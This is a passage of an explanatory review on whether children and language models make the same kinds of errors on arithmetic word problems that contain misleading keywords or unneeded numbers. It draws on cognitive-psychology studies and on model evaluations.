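# Do language models and children fail in the same way on word problems with irrelevant information?

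## What can a number that is not needed reveal about how a problem was solved?

A word problem is a short text that describes a situation and asks a question the reader answers by doing arithmetic on quantities in the text. A typical one gives the number of people at a party and asks how many groups of four they make. Schools teach with word problems at every level. Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015) report in *Word problems* that children make more errors on them than on problems written in numbers alone. Researchers also use word problems to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) found 213 studies from 2022 to 2024 that did so, as they report in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*.

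Children and language models both sometimes make mistakes when a word problem contains a number that the solution does not need. Both may be combining the numbers they find without working out what the text describes, but the fact that both make mistakes is not enough to show this. Few researchers have given children and models the same problems of this kind, so much of the evidence comes from comparing separate studies.

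### Situation models and direct translation

Most theories of word-problem solving assume that the solver first builds a situation model, a representation of who has what and how the quantities relate, and then turns it into a calculation. *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* calls these two steps the most critical. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024), which compares models with children, counts the arithmetic as a further stage. A solver can therefore misunderstand the text, plan the wrong calculation despite understanding it, or plan the right calculation and make an arithmetic error.

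Solvers can also take a shortcut called direct translation, in which they go straight from the numbers and keywords to a calculation without building a situation model. A keyword is a word such as "more", "fewer" or "altogether" that solvers associate with one arithmetic operation. The shortcut is appealing partly because it often works. According to Daroczy and colleagues, textbooks imply that every number in a problem matters and tend to use standard phrases that correlate highly with the correct solution. A pupil who adds whenever "more" appears will get many answers right with little effort.

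A distractor is a number or sentence in a problem that the solution does not need. Researchers can use distractors to help tell which of the two routes a solver took. With a good situation model, the solver can see that the extra number plays no part in the calculation, but a solver who simply gathers up numbers has no reason to leave it out.

### The marble problem

Take the following problem:

"Mia has 12 marbles. She has 4 more marbles than Ben. Her bag has 3 pockets. How many marbles does Ben have?"

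Ben has 8. The problem can mislead a solver in two ways. First, the word "more" suggests addition, but finding Ben's number takes subtraction because Mia has more. Solvers tend to make more errors when a keyword suggests the opposite of the required operation, a pattern researchers call the consistency effect. Second, the 3 pockets are a distractor.

A strategy's error signature is the wrong answer it would produce on a given problem. The table shows the signatures for the original wording and for a version in which "Ben has 4 fewer marbles than Mia" replaces the second sentence.

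| What the solver does | With "4 more than Ben" | With "4 fewer than Mia" |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the relation right, leaves out the pockets | 12 − 4 = 8 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| Gets the relation right, also subtracts the pockets | 12 − 4 − 3 = 5 | 12 − 4 − 3 = 5 |
| Follows the keyword, leaves out the pockets | 12 + 4 = 16 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| Follows the keyword, uses every number | 12 + 4 + 3 = 19 | 12 − 4 − 3 = 5 |

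The four strategies give four different answers when the problem says "more", but only two when it says "fewer", because the keyword then matches the correct operation. A child who answers 8 to the "fewer" version may have understood the situation or may have subtracted just because of the word. In the original problem, the answer 5 suggests someone who worked out the comparison and then also used the number of pockets, but in the reworded problem it fits someone who never worked out the comparison.

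The numbers in a problem matter as much as its wording, because two different mistakes can produce the same answer. If the bag had 8 pockets, a solver who understood the relation correctly but then added the pockets would get 12 − 4 + 8 = 16. A solver who saw "more" and added would also get 16, from 12 + 4. Researchers who want to infer strategies from answers need to check for such overlaps before giving the test.

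How much a distractor can reveal also depends on its content. A solver can leave out the pockets just by noticing that pockets are not marbles. Someone could keep every number next to the word "marbles", discard the rest and still not know who has more. The answer 16 fits this approach. The approach would fail on a sentence such as "Her sister has 3 marbles", because the unneeded number would also be a number of marbles. Success with one distractor is therefore weak evidence of a situation model, and success with several different kinds is better evidence.

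### What errors add to accuracy

Two pupils who each solve eight problems out of ten have the same accuracy, but one may understand comparisons and calculate carelessly while the other follows keywords and meets only two problems in which the keyword misleads. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) makes the general point with Quicksort and Mergesort, two computer procedures that sort a list by different steps but always return the same result. Nobody could tell them apart from their correct outputs, however many they checked. Errors are more informative because strategies that reach the same right answer often make different mistakes.

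*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) uses the same reasoning to distinguish "human-level" performance, which matches or exceeds human accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which also resembles the human pattern of responses and errors. A model that scores the same as a class of nine-year-olds on marble problems performs at their level, but it is like them only if it also makes similar mistakes.

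A single wrong answer is rarely enough to identify its cause. *Tracing Systematic Errors to Personalize Recommendations in Single Digit Multiplication and Beyond* (Savi, Deonovic and colleagues, 2021) discusses a pupil who writes 9 × 9 = 18. The pupil may have added instead of multiplying, or may have found 81 and reversed the digits, an easy mistake in Dutch, where the word for 81 puts the one before the eighty. 18 is also the answer to a neighbouring fact, 2 × 9, and the error could just be a slip. *Identification, Exploration, and Remediation* (Gurung, Baral and colleagues) notes that this ambiguity leads teachers to misjudge what a pupil has misunderstood.

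The marble problem has similar ambiguities. A child who answers 16 may have added because of the word "more", or may have misread the second sentence as "Ben has 4 more marbles than Mia" and built a situation model that fits the misreading. A child who answers 9 may have subtracted the number of pockets instead of the difference (12 − 3), or may have miscounted while taking 4 from 12. A child who answers 19 may understand that the pockets are irrelevant but guess that the questioner wants them included, which is sensible if school has taught the child that every number in a problem is there for a reason.

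Several answers from the same solver narrow the possible explanations. If a child adds in every problem with "more" and subtracts in every problem with "fewer", whatever the situation, misreading is an unlikely cause. Savi and colleagues used this principle in a statistical model, which they applied to more than 25,000 multiplication errors by 335 learners. The model gives more weight to a cause that could account for many of a learner's errors, but it can only identify causes that the researchers have listed.

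### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time. In Strohmaier and colleagues' description for mathematics teachers, the program first splits the problem into tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. It repeats this until it produces a token that marks the end. The probabilities come from training on a very large amount of text. Because the program picks partly at random, the same model can answer a problem with 8 one time and 19 the next. This is one reason a single answer is weak evidence about a model. Strohmaier and colleagues gave each model each problem five times.

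Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer, for example "Ben has 4 fewer than Mia, so 12 − 4 = 8". Developers train reasoning models specifically to write a long chain of thought before they answer. A model computes each token from the text before it, including the steps it has already written, so those steps can affect the answer. They may not be a full account of how the model reached it.

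### Shared difficulty, shared errors and shared process

"Fail in the same way" can mean several things. If a child and a model both get the marble problem wrong, they share a difficulty, but they don't share an error if the child answers 19 and the model answers 5. If both answer 19, they share an error but may not share a process, because the child may be following a classroom rule while the model's answer has a quite different origin.

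Shared difficulty is the easiest to measure. Geirhos and colleagues use a quantity called error consistency, which captures how far two solvers fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Let a child and a model each solve 80 of 100 problems. If their failures were unrelated, they would both succeed on about 64 problems and both fail on about 4, an expected agreement of 68%. Now suppose that they in fact agree on 84, because 12 of their 20 failures fall on the same problems. The formula is

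κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

which here gives (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means that the two always fail together. In their own experiments, on recognising objects in pictures, neural networks tended to fail on the same images as one another but agreed with people hardly more than chance.

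Error consistency requires that both solvers face exactly the same word problems and that neither is perfect or at the level of guessing. The second requirement is hard to meet with recent models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in 2025, solved all 213 of the standard problems that Strohmaier and colleagues gave it, in all five attempts, which left no errors to compare. The measure also records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so two different wrong answers, such as 19 and 5, count as agreement.

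Comparing which questions are difficult can give a different impression of how alike students and models are than comparing their errors. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ranked questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, by how many of 21 models answered them correctly, and compared this ranking with the questions' difficulty for real students. For mathematics the rank correlation was a modest 0.39, where 1 would mean the same order. More than 90% of the models solved about a third of the questions that students found hardest.

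Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared the wrong answers of models and students on 3,202 multiple-choice questions from mathematics and five other subjects. When a model erred, it picked the students' most common wrong option between 49% and 59% of the time, depending on the model. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched the students' choice about a third of the time. The resemblance is clear but perhaps shallow, because test writers design wrong options to be tempting, and an option can tempt different solvers for different reasons. Neither study used marble-type problems or focused on young children, and the two used different questions and models, so their figures can't be combined into a single measure of similarity.

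Shared process is the hardest to establish, because two solvers can give the same answers and still work differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level behaviour the "ascription fallacy". Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted human choices better than models designed for the individual tasks. But Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) recount in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that it often still fit people's choices after researchers removed the task instructions or made them misleading. People rely on the instructions to know what to do, so Centaur was probably reaching the same choices in a different way.

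The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn held that two processes count as the same only if they follow the same step-by-step procedure, carried out with the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues consider that too strict for comparing a brain with a neural network. For word problems, it would rule out a match between children and models before anyone ran a test. It is more useful to compare their strategies, that is, whether the calculation depends on the relations in the situation or only on the numbers and keywords. A child and a model could share a strategy in this sense with nothing else in common.

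Strohmaier and colleagues argue that models translate directly, because they produce text from probabilities over tokens and never construct a situation model. This doesn't follow, because a model that outputs one token at a time could still construct a situation model of Mia and Ben when it computes those probabilities. Better evidence comes from changing the problem, for instance by replacing "more" with "fewer" or the pockets with a sister's marbles, and checking whether the answers change as one strategy predicts and another does not.

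A model's chain of thought explains how it solved a problem only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Richardson and colleagues regard written reasoning as a partial and unreliable record of that process. Even an accurate record may leave out why the model chose an operation, which matters most here. The line "12 + 4 = 16", for example, shows the addition but not the reason for it. A distractor allows one check on the written reasoning. If a model writes that the pockets are irrelevant, but its answers shift when someone deletes the sentence about them, that sentence influenced the answers in a way the written steps left out.

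## Do children build a model of the situation or follow keywords?

In 1985 the psychologists Walter Kintsch and James Greeno described in detail how a reader turns a word problem into a calculation. Their account combines a general theory of reading with an earlier model of arithmetic by Riley, Greeno and Heller. Kintsch (1983), in *Comprehending Word Arithmetic Problems*, had already sketched the main steps. Fletcher (1985), in *Understanding and solving arithmetic word problems*, turned the account into WORDPRO, a computer program that simulates how third graders solve simple problems. Because the program has to spell out every step, it shows clearly what building a situation model involves and what a child who follows keywords leaves out.

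### From text to calculation

In one of WORDPRO's problems, Joe had three marbles, Tom then gave him five, and the question is how many Joe has now. The reader first breaks each sentence into propositions, which are small units of meaning such as "Joe has something" and "there are three marbles". The reader then assigns the propositions to a set, which has slots for the kind of object, the number, and details that distinguish it from other sets, such as the owner and the time. The first sentence produces a set of three marbles that belonged to Joe at the start.

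The reader builds two representations in parallel, a text base that holds everything the text states and a situation model that holds only what the solution needs. Kintsch explains that if the problem mentioned that the marbles were blue, the colour would enter the text base but not affect the situation model.

In the second sentence, "gave" signals a transfer, so the reader sets up a schema, a ready-made structure with places for a starting set, a transferred set and a resulting set. Joe's three marbles fill the first place and Tom's five fill the second, so the reader looks for a result. The question fills the third place with an unknown number, and the reader chooses a calculation only at this point. Because the start and the gain are known and the result is not, the reader adds. WORDPRO does this by placing three and then five imaginary blocks in its short-term memory and counting them.

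Some steps rely on conventions that children have to learn. If Joe has 3 marbles and Tom has 5, and the question is how many they have altogether, the reader must infer that the two sets make up the total. Kintsch points out that this inference does not follow logically from the text and is justified only because readers know how word problems work.

The marble problem about Mia and Ben needs a different schema, with places for a larger set, a smaller set and the difference between them. Mia's 12 marbles are the larger set, and the difference is 4. Ben's marbles are the smaller set, which is unknown, so the solver subtracts. The word "more" shows who has the larger set, but the operation depends on which number is missing. The 3 pockets would form a separate set that has no place in the schema.

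### Three types of problem

Riley, Greeno and Heller sorted simple addition and subtraction problems into three types. In change problems, someone gains or loses objects, as Joe does. Combine problems join two sets into a total, and compare problems state how much larger one set is than another. Problems within each type differ in which number is unknown. Fletcher lists 14 varieties. In one of them, Larry has seven oranges, three more than Jeff, and the solver has to find how many Jeff has. The marble problem without its pockets matches this variety.

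Kintsch names three sources of difficulty. A child may lack the schema or the arithmetic, may know both but not connect them to the wording, or may have to hold too much in short-term memory. WORDPRO estimates this memory load by counting its steps and the items it carries from one sentence to the next. Larry's problem and an easier-looking one, in which Liz has four dollars and Sarah has three dollars more than Liz, both take 13 steps and match on the program's other measures.

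By these measures the two problems should be equally hard, but the keyword suggests the right operation for Sarah's dollars and the wrong one for Jeff's oranges. If people find Larry's problem harder, the cause must be something WORDPRO doesn't simulate. The program starts from propositions that a researcher has prepared, so it cannot misread a sentence.

### Objections to fixed schemas

*Semantic congruence in arithmetic*, a review by Gros, Thibaut and Sander (2020), describes several findings that a fixed set of schemas does not explain well. In 1985 De Corte, Verschaffel and De Win gave children a problem that began "Bob got 2 cookies". Bob now has 5, and the children had to work out how many he had at the start. 36% solved it. When the researchers changed the opening to "Bob had some cookies. He got 2 more cookies", 55% solved it, although the schema was the same.

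The result is also hard to explain if children only follow keywords. The solution is 5 − 2, so a child who adds on seeing the new word "more" should have done worse on the second version. Instead, more children solved it, probably because the rewording made it easier to see that Bob owned some cookies before the story began.

Adults also don't always use the schema that the wording suggests. Thevenot and Oakhill asked adults how many more marbles John and Tom have altogether than Paul, when John has 29, Tom 13 and Paul 26. People usually added John's and Tom's marbles and then subtracted Paul's. When the numbers were 749, 323 and 746, they tended to subtract Paul's 746 from John's 749 and then add Tom's 323. The wording was the same, so they must have understood how the quantities were related well enough to choose an easier calculation.

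Findings like these led many researchers to prefer a theory by Kurt Reusser, in which the reader first imagines the events described and then reduces them to the quantities that matter. The theory helps explain a result Hudson reported in 1983. Kindergartners who saw 5 birds and 3 worms had much more trouble with "How many more birds than worms are there?" than with "How many birds won't get a worm?" The second question describes an event a child can picture.

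The steps may also not happen in a fixed order. Roth, Nuerk and colleagues (2025), in *Can't help processing numbers with text*, report eye-tracking evidence that people process the text and the numbers of a word problem at the same time. A solver may therefore start thinking about a calculation while still working out the situation. Despite these objections, building a situation model still differs from direct translation, because in every version of the theory the calculation depends on how the quantities relate.

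### Correct solutions to misunderstood problems

A child can build a situation model and still get the answer wrong if the model doesn't match the situation in the problem. *The role of understanding in solving word problems* (Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues, 1988) looked for this kind of error. According to Koedinger and Nathan (2004), the researchers gave first graders 18 categories of one-step problems, both as stories and as matching numeric problems. They also asked children to recall the stories, either before or after solving them, and to supply the question for problems that lacked one.

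Children who solved a problem correctly tended to recall its structure accurately. When children made errors, their answers were often right for the problem as they had understood it. These misunderstandings were systematic and more common when the language was abstract or ambiguous.

The researchers then reproduced the children's errors in a computer simulation by changing how the program interpreted language, while leaving its knowledge of how sets relate intact. WORDPRO skips this interpretation step. The simulation result suggests that many first graders who fail on word problems know how parts and wholes work but do not know what a phrase such as "more than" means in a particular sentence.

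A child who answers 16 to the marble problem may have misread it rather than followed the keyword. Asking the child to retell the problem can help separate the two causes, though a child who retells it after solving may change the story to fit the answer. Cummins and colleagues reduced this risk by also asking children to retell problems before solving them.

### The consistency effect in adults

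Most of the evidence for direct translation comes from compare problems. Researchers call a compare problem inconsistent when its keyword suggests the wrong operation and consistent when it suggests the right one. A student who follows a misleading keyword and uses the opposite operation makes a reversal error. Lewis and Mayer reported in 1987 that 13% of undergraduates made reversal errors on inconsistent problems, compared with fewer than 1% on consistent problems. The students knew how to add and subtract, so weak arithmetic is an unlikely cause.

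Hegarty, Mayer and Green tracked undergraduates' eye movements in 1992. The students took longer on inconsistent problems and spent the extra time rereading parts of the text after their first read-through. Even students who made few errors needed more time when the problem said "less than" instead of "more than".

Hegarty, Mayer and Monk (1995), in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, proposed that these patterns reflect two strategies: unsuccessful solvers translate the wording directly into arithmetic, and successful solvers build a situation model. The participants were again undergraduates, and the researchers classed those who made errors on inconsistent problems as unsuccessful. In the first experiment, unsuccessful solvers looked mainly at the numbers and at relational terms such as "more than", whereas successful solvers also looked back at the names of the things being compared.

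The second experiment tested what the students remembered. A student who built a situation model should remember which shop was cheaper, even after forgetting the exact words, while one who worked from keywords may remember the words but mix up the shops. The researchers report that both experiments supported the two-strategy account.

Where people look is only indirect evidence of their strategy. A student who understands the situation but finds the calculation hard may also stare at the numbers. The memory experiment does not have this weakness, and it tests what the student remembers of the problem after solving it.

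### What children add to the picture

Children show the consistency effect too. In 1993, Stern summarised six studies of elementary school pupils and found far more errors on inconsistent than on consistent compare problems. Later studies have mixed results on whether children also differ in strategy, as the undergraduates did.

van der Schoot, Bakker Arkema and colleagues (2009), in *The consistency effect depends on markedness in less successful but not successful*, problem solvers, tested 60 Dutch pupils aged 10 to 12 while a camera tracked their eyes. In a typical inconsistent problem, wine costs 7 euros a bottle at Aldi, which is 2 euros more than at Boni, and the child has to find the price of 4 bottles at Boni. The answer is 4 × 5 = 20, and a reversal error gives 4 × 9 = 36. Half of the problems used "times more" or "times less" instead, so that the first step was a multiplication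 or division.

Each child solved eight problems, two of each kind. The researchers compared the 20 children who made the fewest errors with the 20 who made the most. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Group | "More", consistent | "More", inconsistent | "Less", consistent | "Less", inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More successful | 2.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 20% |
| Less successful | 62.5% | 65% | 55% | 97.5% |

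The less successful group did not perform like children who rely on keywords alone and calculate well. Such children would solve every consistent problem and fail every inconsistent one. The less successful group got more than half of the consistent problems wrong, although following the keyword would have given them the right first step. They must have had other difficulties, perhaps with the "times" problems or with the second calculation. They also solved 35% of the inconsistent problems with "more", where following the keyword would have given a wrong answer.

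But when inconsistent problems said "less", 39 of the less successful children's 40 answers were wrong. With "more" problems, these children looked back at the important parts of the text for longer when the problem was inconsistent (about 2.9 seconds on average) than when it was consistent (1.9 seconds). With "less" problems, the difference was smaller (2.3 and 2.0 seconds). van der Schoot and colleagues conclude that these children can build a situation model when the problem says "more" but tend not to when it says "less".

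That conclusion rests on few answers, since each percentage comes from 20 children who solved two problems each. The study also did not separate reversals from other wrong answers, so the 39 wrong answers may not all be keyword errors. One result counts against applying the undergraduate findings directly to children. Both groups of children looked back at numbers and relational terms for roughly twice as long as at the shop names, so the less successful children did not neglect the names as the unsuccessful undergraduates had.

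*Word Problem Solving in Contemporary Math Education* (Boonen and colleagues, 2016), another Dutch study, used nearly the same task but found a different pattern. It divided 80 sixth graders into successful and less successful solvers by their scores on a national mathematics test, which avoids sorting them by the same answers the study was meant to explain. On average, the pupils solved 3.6 of 4 consistent problems and about 3 of 4 inconsistent ones. Less successful solvers showed the consistency effect with both "more" and "less", while successful solvers showed it only with "less". The two studies' results differ on whether weaker solvers cope with an inconsistent "more", but in both, an inconsistent "less" caused trouble.

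The largest gap comes from an Italian study. In *The role of working memory updating, inhibition, fluid intelligence, and reading comprehension*, Passolunghi, Duque De Blas and colleagues (2022) gave 182 fourth and fifth graders 12 compare problems. In one problem, a pair of Adidas sneakers costs €30 at Walmart and €6 more at Decathlon. The Decathlon price is €5 less than the price of a pair of Nikes. The Nikes cost 30 + 6 + 5 = €41, but a child who adds for "more" and subtracts for "less" gets 30 + 6 − 5 = €31.

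On average, the children solved 3.3 of the 4 problems in which every keyword matched the operation, and 1.3 of the 4 in which none did. Adding a second operation made much less difference. They solved an average of 2.7 one-step problems and 1.9 two-step problems. Longer calculations alone therefore can't explain why problems are hard when the keywords don't match the operations.

### Skipping the situation or stumbling over the sentence?

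The consistency effect could occur even if solvers build a situation model. Lewis and Mayer proposed that people prefer the information in a certain order. After a sentence about Mia's marbles, readers expect the next one to introduce Ben and relate him to Mia, as in "Ben has 4 fewer marbles than Mia". To put "She has 4 more marbles than Ben" in that order, the reader has to swap the names and change "more" to "fewer".

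A reader who swaps the names but forgets to change "more" to "fewer" ends up with "Ben has 4 more marbles than Mia" and answers 16. Someone who follows the keyword "more" would give the same answer, so we need other evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

Some of that evidence supports rearrangement. Verschaffel in 1994 and Pape in 2003 asked people to retell compare problems, and successful solvers often retold the inconsistent ones in the preferred order. Rearrangement could also explain why the effects are larger with "less" than with "more". Linguists have found that "less" is harder to process and to remember accurately, so a sentence containing it could be harder to rearrange. The rule "add if more, subtract if less" doesn't explain the difference, because it treats the two words alike. Arithmetic doesn't explain it either, because an inconsistent problem with "less" requires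 addition, which is usually easier than subtraction.

Reading ability also matters. When van der Schoot and colleagues controlled for reading comprehension, the difference between the two groups' patterns disappeared, but it remained when they controlled for working memory. Boonen and colleagues found that, among successful solvers, better readers had less trouble with an inconsistent "less". Passolunghi and colleagues found that reading comprehension was the best predictor of overall success. These results fit the explanation that children have difficulty understanding the sentence, although poor readers may also be more inclined to fall back on keywords.

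The two explanations predict different answers when a keyword misleads but there is no comparison to rearrange. In one of Fletcher's combine problems, Larry and Sally have twelve kittens altogether, three are Larry's, and the child must find how many are Sally's. A child who adds because of "altogether" will answer 15. The rearrangement account gives no reason to expect this answer, because the problem doesn't require the reader to swap two names. Frequent answers of 15 would be good evidence of keyword use, particularly from children who can retell the problem correctly.

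Both causes may contribute to errors on compare problems. Difficulty understanding the sentence explains why "less" is harder and why reading skill matters, but "more" may also draw solvers towards addition. A different kind of experiment supports this possibility.

### A rule that successful solvers still have

In 2013, Lubin and colleagues asked whether people who get inconsistent problems right never think of the rule "add if more, subtract if less", or think of it and hold it back. Houdé and Borst, two members of the team, describe the work in *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* (2014).

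The method, negative priming, is based on the idea that people who have just suppressed a response should find it harder to use immediately afterwards. Participants solve problems in pairs. In the first, Bill might have 20 marbles, five more than John, and the question is how many John has. To answer 15, participants have to resist adding when they see the word "more". In the second problem, the keyword gives the right operation, so the rule they just resisted would help. The researchers compare performance on this second problem with performance on a similar problem that follows a neutral one. If participants are slower or less accurate after a problem like the marble one, that is a sign that they suppressed the rule.

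Lubin and colleagues found this effect in both children and adults. Houdé and Borst conclude that people of all ages must inhibit the rule to solve such problems, and that children improve partly because they get better at inhibiting it. If so, solvers do not divide into those who follow keywords and those who build a situation model. A child who correctly answers 15 may have been as tempted to add on reading "more" as a child who answers 25, and we cannot tell from the answer alone.

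Rearranging a sentence does not easily explain the result, because the second problem is already in the preferred order. Another possible explanation is that the fresh memory of subtracting in a problem with "more" slows participants down when the next "more" requires addition. The delay would then come from the previous problem, not from suppressing a long-established rule.

Differences between children give the suppression account only limited support. Passolunghi and colleagues measured inhibition with the Stroop task, in which children name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. Children who did better on this task also solved more word problems, even after controlling for intelligence, reading and memory. But the link was equally strong for consistent and inconsistent problems, with a standardised weight of 0.16 for each. If inhibition helped mainly by blocking misleading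 keywords, the link should be stronger for inconsistent problems. The Stroop task may measure something more general than the ability to ignore a misleading keyword.

A different skill, updating, predicted success on inconsistent problems but not on consistent ones. Updating means replacing information in memory when it is no longer needed. The researchers tested it by reading out lists of eight things and asking for the three smallest. The result fits the idea that an inconsistent problem makes a child revise a first interpretation, whether that interpretation came from a keyword or from a misread sentence.

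### Why keywords persist

Children have good reasons to keep using keywords. In *How Keywords Impact Word-Problem Performance*, Hardy, Douglas and colleagues observe that schools often teach pupils to look for them. They examined the equations that 112 third graders wrote for four problems with the word "more", and they call the strategy erroneous because "more" does not always mean addition. According to Passolunghi and colleagues, teachers also often fail to stress how easily pupils can go wrong on inconsistent compare problems.

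How well the strategy works depends on the problems a pupil is given. Eight of the 14 problems in Fletcher's list contain "more", "less" or "altogether". The table shows the results of always adding for "more" and "altogether" and always subtracting for "less".

| Problem, shortened | Keyword calculation | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy has 2 dimes and Sarah has 6. How many altogether? | 2 + 6 | 2 + 6 |
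| Larry and Sally have 12 kittens altogether. Larry has 3. How many has Sally? | 12 + 3 | 12 − 3 |
| Dan has 6 books and Jill has 2. How many more has Dan? | 6 + 2 | 6 − 2 |
| Dennis has 11 apples and Fred has 6. How many less has Fred? | 11 − 6 | 11 − 6 |
| Liz has 4 dollars. Sarah has 3 more than Liz. How many has Sarah? | 4 + 3 | 4 + 3 |
| Anne has 9 flowers. Kathy has 5 less than Anne. How many has Kathy? | 9 − 5 | 9 − 5 |
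| Larry has 7 oranges, 3 more than Jeff. How many has Jeff? | 7 + 3 | 7 − 3 |
| Alice has 6 horses, 5 less than Doris. How many has Doris? | 6 − 5 | 6 + 5 |

The rule gives the right operation four times out of eight, no better than chance. But researchers designed this list to cover each type of problem once, and schools need not use the types equally. If nine out of ten keyword problems in a textbook were like those about Lucy, Liz and Anne, a pupil could choose the right operation 90% of the time without working out the situations. Daroczy and colleagues noted that the standard phrases in textbooks tend to match the correct solution.

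Small choices of wording can make the rule look even better. The other six problems in the list are change problems with none of the three keywords, but in Kintsch's version of the problem about Joe, Tom gives him "5 more marbles". The solution is an addition, so a pupil who adds whenever "more" appears will choose the right operation.

Houdé and Borst describe a similar habit in younger children, who often think that the longer of two rows contains more objects even when the numbers are equal. Picture books may encourage this by showing one giraffe, two hippopotamuses and three crocodiles in rows of increasing length. In both cases the shortcut matches a real pattern in what children see, and it fails only on exceptions.

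Pupils can also use regularities other than keywords. In a study by Bassok, Chase and Martin that Gros and colleagues describe, people invented word problems about given pairs of objects. They wrote more division than addition problems for tulips and vases, but mostly addition problems for tulips and daffodils. Most division problems in textbooks likewise paired things such as containers and contents. A pupil who has learned not to rely on the word "more" could still choose an operation from the objects in the story, without working out how their numbers are related.

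## What do children do with a number they do not need?

A distractor is a number that a word problem includes but does not need. It tests whether children can choose which numbers to use, whereas a misleading keyword can make them choose the wrong operation. Most experiments have found that children solve fewer word problems when there is a distractor, but a study of 444 Dutch pupils found hardly any difference. Researchers disagree about why children use the extra number when they do.

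### Experiments in which distractors caused errors

For *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems* (1984), K. Denise Muth tested 200 sixth graders on problems like those in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US-wide test of what pupils have learned. Muth added unneeded information to some problems and made the grammar of others more complicated. The unneeded information lowered accuracy, but the harder grammar had no significant effect, so the unneeded information probably does more than make a problem harder to read. Reading skill still mattered, since reading and arithmetic skills together accounted for 54% of the variation in pupils' accuracy, with 14% due to reading alone, 8% to arithmetic alone and 32% shared by the two.

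In *Extraneous information and extra steps in arithmetic word problems*, Muth (1992) gave 140 eighth graders problems with unneeded numbers and problems with extra calculation steps. Both made the pupils less accurate. Mostafavi (2024) notes in *The effect of irrelevant numbers and language compatibility* that the extra steps lowered accuracy more than the extra numbers did. Muth also had pupils think aloud and found several misconceptions about word problems. In a 1991 article that Mostafavi cites, Muth suggested that many pupils wrongly believe they must use every number in the text.

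Some younger children use every number in a problem. Mostafavi reports that a 1987 study by Englert, Culatta and Horn found that second and fourth graders did worse on addition problems with an unneeded number, and that many of them regularly used all the numbers. If a problem requires 3 + 4 and also mentions a 6, these children would answer 13 instead of 7.

Using an unneeded number is not always the most common mistake. Researchers in Chicago sorted the errors that 214 second graders made on seven word problems. The children left out a needed number more often (17.4%) than they used an unneeded one (6.5%). Only some of the problems contained an unneeded number, so the second figure understates how often children used one when it was there.

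Two studies of sixth graders combined distractors with misleading keywords. Mostafavi gave 12 compare problems to 70 pupils in Arak, Iran. In one problem, pupils learn how far a family hiked on Sunday and how many times longer Saturday's hike was, and have to find Saturday's distance. The distractor version adds how much further the family walked on Friday than on Sunday. The inconsistent version describes Sunday's hike as so many times shorter than Saturday's, which suggests division although pupils still have to multiply.

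Pupils scored lower with the distractor than without it, lower still with the inconsistent wording, and lowest with both. They all solved the plain problems first, so the comparison depends on the sets being equally hard in other respects. In *The effect of an irrelevant number and language consistency*, Czech researchers used a safer design, giving different versions of a problem to groups of equally able pupils. They also found that each feature made the problem harder and that both together lowered success further. Combining the features also changed the pupils' strategies and errors, so the two difficulties did not simply add up.

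The Czech researchers also noticed that unfamiliar decimals could matter more than the features they were studying. Some pupils could apparently handle a relation between whole numbers but failed when the numbers were decimals. A distractor may therefore have no visible effect if pupils are already struggling with the arithmetic.

### Dutch pupils who mostly left the number out

In *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, Marian Hickendorff expected distractors to make problems harder, especially for younger pupils, and tested this with 444 pupils in grades 3 to 6 at seven Dutch schools. In one problem, 684 contestants take part in a cycling race, 248 drop out, and the pupil has to work out how many finish. The version with a distractor mentions that the contestants come from 10 different countries. In a two-step problem, Linda works 4 days for 37 euros a day and then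 buys a box of DVDs for 24 euros. The distractor there is that the box contains 3 DVDs.

The test contained 16 word problems with a distractor and 16 without, given in two sessions about a week apart. The two sets required matching calculations. Hickendorff varied which stories and numbers went with the distractor, so that neither the stories nor the numbers could explain a difference in scores between the sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

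| Grade | One step, no distractor | One step, distractor | Two steps, no distractor | Two steps, distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6 | 18.5 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 37.8 | 35.1 | 24.7 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 65.1 | 57.6 | 49.6 | 44.6 |
| 6 | 75.6 | 73.1 | 64.1 | 58.1 |
| All | 48.8 | 45.0 | 35.6 | 32.2 |

In every grade, pupils did slightly worse on problems with a distractor, but the overall effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.42). If distractors made no difference, about 42% of such studies would still find a gap at least this large by chance. The effect also did not differ significantly between grades.

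Whatever strategy the pupils used, they usually left the extra number out. Their success rate with a distractor was more than nine-tenths of their rate without one, whereas a pupil who used every number would get almost every problem with a distractor wrong. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that children generally use every number they find.

### How small an effect could the Dutch study detect?

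The distractors may have had an effect despite this result. Hickendorff tested whether distractors make word problems harder in general, using a statistical model that treats the problems in the study as a sample of all those someone might write. Word problems differ in difficulty for many other reasons, so a small effect is hard to detect with only 16 problems of each kind.

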